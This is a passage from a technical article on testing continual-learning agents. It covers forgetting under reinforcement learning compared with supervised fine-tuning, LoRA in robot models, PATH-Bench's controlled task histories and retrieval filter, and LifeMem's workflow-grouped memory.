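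Newer work pays more attention to the conditions of the comparison. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends comparing methods on the same task sequences and with the same storage budget. It notes that on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, plain fine-tuning can transfer better than lifelong-learning methods while retaining less. *PATH-Bench* (2026) repeatedly tests an agent on one fixed task after different histories, some chosen mainly to help and others mainly to hurt. The agent learns only from the tasks between tests, so practice on the test cannot explain a change in performance. The DARPA sequences varied the order of tasks but did not control the tasks' effects in this way.

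The order of the checks matters too. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026), a study of models trained on one kind of text after another, first confirms that the model has learned something it could forget. It then checks that the effect recurs in repeated runs, that the method beats a standard remedy given equal resources, and that the result holds for other task orders and other kinds of data. The StarCraft agent with compressed memory shows why the check for learning should come first.

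### A procedure for reaching a verdict

1. Before the trial, write down which properties the agent's job requires and the largest acceptable loss on each old task. Fix the task orders, the number of lifetimes, and the limits on memory and computation.
2. Check that the agent learned each task to a minimum standard. Count a task below that standard as a failure to learn, and leave it out of the retention score.
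3. Judge retention task by task. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its change in performance is above the acceptable loss, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes that limit, run more lifetimes.
4. Judge transfer by comparing learning curves with those of a fresh agent, after related, unrelated and mixed histories. Don't rely on a high jumpstart ratio.
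5. Compare the agent with plain fine-tuning and with a simple alternative that Lillo and Cheney use, which learns each new task from scratch, stores the policy and reuses it only when the same task returns. Give every agent the same resources.
6. If the builder claims that retention and transfer work together, test all four versions, with each component on and off.
7. Repeat the trial in a second environment if the agent will have to work in more than one.
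8. State the verdict together with its limits. With long blocks, for example, the driving agent probably lost less than 2 points on average across its old tasks, and it earned about two and a half times as much reward while learning as single-task experts did. The published scores do not establish whether it selected the right knowledge to reuse, whether its retention and transfer components helped each other, or how much memory it would need for a longer life.

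## Testing language-model agents that learn from experience

Suppose a large language model plans the household robot's searches. After failing to find the mug, the robot can store the lesson in the model's weights, changing them so that the model plans differently next time. Or it can leave the weights unchanged and store the lesson in a note, such as "after breakfast, try the hall first". A retrieval program later finds the note and adds it to the model's prompt, the text given to the model before it acts.

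Reinforcement learning usually scores a model's own attempts and changes its weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most agents with an external memory leave the model unchanged and only retrieve text. They store past attempts, workflows or written skills, and the model reads those that resemble the current task. The agent MemRL also keeps its model frozen, but it uses rewards to update a usefulness score for each memory.

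The three requirements take different forms depending on whether the agent learns by changing its weights or by storing notes in an outside memory. When training changes the weights, retention covers everything the model could do beforehand, including abilities from pretraining that nobody has listed as tasks. Transfer means better performance on tasks outside the training. With an outside memory, a note can survive intact and still be useless, because the search no longer finds it or because the model overlooks it among ten other notes in the prompt. Selection becomes a visible step in which the system chooses what enters the prompt. The systems view predicts that the best choice depends on the form of the notes.

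### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If two of five answers are correct, the average reward is .4, so correct answers get +.6 and wrong ones −.4. The method is on-policy, meaning that the current model writes the answers it learns from.

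They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the loss elsewhere, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

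| Model and training | Arithmetic: gain / loss | Knowledge: gain / loss | Instructions: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

On instructions, GRPO forgot less but also learned less. On arithmetic, it learned far more and forgot nothing, so it did not forget less simply because it learned less.

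In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model, which learned mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model, which learned to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on older abilities, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after the mathematics training.

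Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and on-policy learning favours the one closest to what the model already does. Suppose the robot's model chooses plan A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work. Discarding the failures leaves B and C in their old proportions, at 75% and 25%. A teacher who always demonstrates C would push the model to 100% C. The KL divergence measures how far each new policy is from the old one:

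KL = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability).

The result is 0.92 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from right-or-wrong rewards converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence.

They tested the idea on a small image classifier. When they trained it on supervised labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the benefit comes from which answers the model learns, and supervised training can have it too. Divergence, measured from the old policy to the new one, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation.

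The evidence linking divergence to forgetting is weaker in language models. Divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' own models, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of .52, which means it explained only about 27%. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each comparison had only six data points. There is therefore better evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting than there is for why it does.

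The most useful finding for people building agents may be that training data need not be regenerated after every model update. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then trained it on the correct ones with ordinary supervised learning. Forgetting was mild or absent. Answers generated only once, by the original model, did not give the same protection.

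In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, however, on-policy learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. By contrast, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that on-policy updates barely disturb old behaviour that is well separated from the new. The result assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone does not provide.

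### Robot models that barely forget

Those experiments taught each model only one new task. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested longer sequences with vision-language-action models, which are pretrained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used GRPO with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights W₀ of a layer and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

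W = W₀ + BA.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full layer.

The researchers used plain fine-tuning, training on one task after another without protecting old skills. On three sets of LIBERO robot tasks, average forgetting was at most 1 percentage point, and it stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks. Success on tasks outside the training rose by 3 to 6 points. Elastic weight consolidation had very little forgetting to prevent, and it made learning harder. On one set, it finished with 66.1% success, compared with 81.2% for plain fine-tuning.

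Removing any one of three ingredients ruined the result on that set:

| Version | Success before training | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, GRPO, LoRA | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Supervised training in place of GRPO | 56.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| No LoRA | 56.9% | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Small network in place of the large model | 66.8% | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The small network's forgetting score looks moderate only because it had learned so little.

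The role of LoRA is less clear. Training with a rank-512 LoRA correction caused only 0.6 points of forgetting, although its weight changes had about the same average effective rank as those of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA prevents a few layers from changing drastically. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about nine times as much overall as the standard LoRA version, so lowering its learning rate might have given some of the same protection. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA "learns less and forgets more" than standard fine-tuning in supervised language-model training. Builders should therefore not rely on LoRA alone to prevent forgetting.

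*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the general finding about large robot models. Neither result shows selective transfer, because testing for it would require histories of unrelated and conflicting tasks. Hu and colleagues also give the model a written instruction for every task, so it does not have to infer which task it is performing.

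### Losses within a single training set

A model can forget without ever changing task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed models' success on individual problems while training them on one fixed collection. They split each change in performance into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

The attained gain is the rise from the starting result to the best result so far, and the unrecovered loss is the drop from that best result to the current one. If the success rate on a problem rises from .2 to .9 and then falls to .5, the attained gain is .7, the unrecovered loss is .4 and the net gain is .3.

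An 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics had an average attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5. It lost more than half of what it had gained, but its overall score still rose by 10.7 points. When the researchers mixed in training on earlier correct answers, the attained gain fell to 22.1 points and the unrecovered loss to 4.5, which raised final success from 34.4% to 41.3%.

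This is partly because of how GRPO learns. It compares each answer to a problem with the average, so the model learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong. The model can gradually lose a solution it has mastered, and once it no longer produces any correct answers, it has nothing to reinforce. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of order separately through supervised training on successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run. In all six settings, presenting the answers in their original order caused more loss than shuffling them.

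Replay reduced the loss in seven of eight reinforcement-learning settings. The exception was a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, where the unrecovered loss was 1.7 with replay and 0.2 without it. But the model without replay had stopped learning early and solved 31.8% of the puzzles, while the model with replay solved 58.6%.

These findings are compatible with the 2025 studies, which reported average scores on benchmarks of other abilities. A model can keep those averages steady while losing the ability to solve particular problems in the subject it is practising. A retention test should therefore track individual problems as well as averages. All the language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is still unknown.

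### When a note survives but does not help

With an outside memory, the tester can inspect each stage between storing a note and using it. If the robot has stopped looking in the hall, four checks locate the fault:

1. Search the store for the note about the hall. If it is missing, the agent has deleted or overwritten it.
2. Look at what the retrieval program returned. If the note exists but isn't there, retrieval has failed.
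3. Put the note in the prompt by hand, with no others. If the robot still fails, the note is unclear, out of date or wrong for this task.
4. Add the other retrieved notes. If success falls only now, they are drowning out or contradicting the useful one.

An ordinary forgetting score combines all four faults into one number. It also does not account for a safeguard that weight training lacks. If an agent uses a frozen model, emptying the agent's memory restores its original abilities exactly.

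### Controlled histories of help and harm

LifelongAgentBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests language-model agents on sequences of tasks, including database tasks covering 22 SQL skills. A pilot study for *PATH-Bench* ran four agents through 50 of its tasks in two orders. One agent, Clin, fell from first to fourth in average performance when the order changed. Each order was run with only three random seeds, so some of that change may be noise, but the result is still a good reason not to rank agents on a single order.

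*PATH-Bench* therefore controls what comes before each test. It uses 120 single-turn programming tasks and 120 multi-turn tool-use tasks. The researchers removed tasks that strong models already solved. They tested how the remaining tasks were related by giving a language model one solved task as an example and measuring whether the model's score on another task rose or fell. They did this for every ordered pair of tasks with three models, and classified a relation as helpful, harmful or neutral if at least two models agreed, which they did for about 85% of pairs.

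Each sequence then has three stages:

1. The agent attempts a chosen task, the probe, with an empty memory. This gives the cold score.
2. It works through five helpful tasks and attempts the probe again, which gives the warm score.
3. It works through 100 more tasks, 70% of them helpful in one condition and 70% harmful in the other, and repeats the probe after every 6 to 12 tasks.

Forward transfer is the average of the later probe scores minus the cold score. Backward transfer is the average amount by which those later scores exceed the warm score, counting any shortfall as zero. Forgetting is the average shortfall below the warm score, counting any excess as zero. For example, if the cold score is .40, the warm score is .60 and the later scores are .70, .50 and .45, then forward transfer is .15, backward transfer is .033 and forgetting is .083.

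It follows from these definitions that

forward transfer = warm-up gain + backward transfer − forgetting,

where the warm-up gain is the warm score minus the cold one. This explains a result that otherwise looks odd. After mostly harmful programming histories, HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves past attempts, had the highest forward transfer, 7.0 points, but also forgot 16.2. AutoSkill, which writes reusable skills, had a forward transfer of 6.7 and forgot 7.9. By the formula, HippoRAG-v2 gained about 17 points in the warm-up and then lost 10 on balance, while AutoSkill gained 7 and lost almost nothing. Both ended about 7 points above where they began.

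Chance also raises the last two scores, forgetting and backward transfer. An agent whose true success rate stayed at 50%, scored once per probe as pass or fail, would on average show 25 points of each. Averaging several runs at each probe before comparing probes reduces the problem. The difference between the two scores is safer to interpret than either alone.

The experiments covered eight agents, each with 50 sequences per condition and five runs per sequence. Four agents did worse on programming under both kinds of history than the same model without memory, and three others did worse on tool use. Only MemRL beat the model without memory in all four conditions, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. MemRL is also the only agent that learns from rewards, but its forward transfer on the tool-use probes was negative, so the results only weakly support adding reinforcement learning to a memory.

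Agents that kept detailed solutions did best on programming, and those that kept general rules or workflows did best on tool use. This fits the systems view's claim that the form of storage affects transfer, but doesn't prove it, because the agents also differ in how they retrieve and update their notes.

Recent experience had the strongest effect. In a shorter programming experiment, agents worked through five harmful tasks and then five helpful ones, and seven of the eight did better on the probe after the helpful tasks than after the harmful ones. This is a reason to suspect a retrieval problem rather than permanent loss, but telling them apart would require the checks described above.

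### Filtering what the agent retrieves

*PATH-Bench* also introduces a filter, Selective Experience Use, which works between retrieval and the model. It makes one extra call to a language model, which reads the retrieved material alongside the current task and decides whether to keep the material unchanged, reduce it to a short summary of what might transfer, or ignore it. The filter judges everything retrieved for the task together, so it cannot drop one bad note and keep the rest unchanged. It does not alter the stored memory.

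Three agents used the filter on 20 of the sequences. Forgetting fell in all 12 combinations of agent, task type and history, and forward transfer rose in ten. The largest fall in forgetting was 16.84 points, for HippoRAG-v2 on programming after mostly harmful histories. But forward transfer in that case rose by only 3.32 points and average performance by 1.70. By the formula above, the remaining 13.5 points of the fall must reflect a smaller warm-up gain or less improvement afterwards. The filter made the agent steadier, but much of the apparent gain in retention arose because the agent had improved less and so had less to forget.

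The filter helped AWM, an agent that stores workflows, the most. After mostly helpful programming histories, it raised AWM's forward transfer by 8.39 points and its average performance by 2.93. But it lowered AutoSkill's average performance on programming by 2.2 and 3.3 points under the two kinds of history. AutoSkill already selects among its skills, and a second filter may have removed details it needed. A builder should therefore judge a filter by the agent's success on the tasks, use forgetting as a diagnostic, and account for the extra call the filter requires.

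### Grouping experience by workflow

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, organise memory before the agent searches it. Their agent works in ten environments, from household simulations to online shopping, and its model stays frozen:

1. A language model sorts the first few recorded attempts into groups that follow the same workflow, even if they come from different environments.
2. For each new attempt, the system finds the four most similar ones and asks a language model whether the attempt belongs in one of their groups or needs a new one.
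3. It splits a group that has more than 50 attempts and is too varied.
4. A language model writes a short general skill for each group.
5. For a new task, the agent reads four similar attempts from the same environment, together with the skills of their groups.

To measure how varied a group of attempts is, the system represents each attempt as a vector of length 1 and takes the length of the average vector. Two identical vectors give 1 and two at right angles give .71, so a lower value means more variety. The system splits a large group if its value is below .95.

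The table shows average performance over all the test sets after learning, with versions that use only the recorded attempts or only the skills.

| Model | No memory | Attempts only | Skills only | Both | Best other memory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 41.1 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 43.9 | 39.7 | 46.5 | 43.3 |

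Most of the benefit comes from the recorded attempts. Across the four versions, the interaction between skills and recorded attempts is −7.5, −1.4 and −3.0 for the three models. Having both is still best, but their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

Later learning improved performance on earlier tasks by an average of 3% to 7%, while most of the other methods got worse on them. Part of this advantage depends on task order, because Qiu and colleagues presented similar environments one after another. When they shuffled all the tasks, the lead over the best other method almost disappeared with GPT-4o-mini (39.6 compared with 39.4), but more of it remained with DeepSeek (44.3 compared with 41.9). Storing attempts in groups of five recovered 45% to 65% of the loss from shuffling.

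The evidence for transfer to unfamiliar tasks is encouraging but limited. On airline customer service, which the agent had never practised, success with GPT-4o-mini rose from 32% to 38%, or three more successes in 50 cases. For four environments, the researchers filled the agent's memory with attempts by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, so the experiment tests the reuse of supplied experience more than learning from the agent's own mistakes.

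### Where the comparison with policy learning breaks down

Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent that starts from random weights, a pretrained model may already be able to do a task before training on it. On the longest LIBERO tasks, Hu and colleagues' robot model succeeded 83% of the time before any training on them and 89.8% afterwards, so the retention test covered only about 7 points of new learning. The right baseline is the same model before training, or with an empty memory. This comparison can show that memory lowers performance. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek scored 48.1 on web browsing without memory, and between 32.8 and 34.3 with each of the four memory methods tested.

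The tester also can't be sure that a task is new to the model, because its pretraining data may describe that task or one almost identical. *PATH-Bench* measures relations by their effects instead of guessing them from appearances, but the relations still depend partly on the model that reads the examples. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority verdict on only 66% of the tool-use pairs, even though its own vote counted towards that majority. A tester who changes the underlying model should therefore check the relations again.

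The tightest limit on a language-model agent is how much of its memory it can read at a time. A policy network has to fit all its skills into a fixed set of weights, whereas an outside memory can grow almost without limit, but the model can read only a small part of it at once. LifeMem, for example, retrieves four attempts per task from training data with 12,489 examples. A memory limit in megabytes hardly constrains such an agent, so the trial should limit how much text it may read per task and how many extra model calls it may make. To measure how the agent performs as its memory grows, the tester can keep one useful note in the store, increase the number of unrelated notes from 100 to 10,000, and record how often the agent still finds the useful note and succeeds with it.
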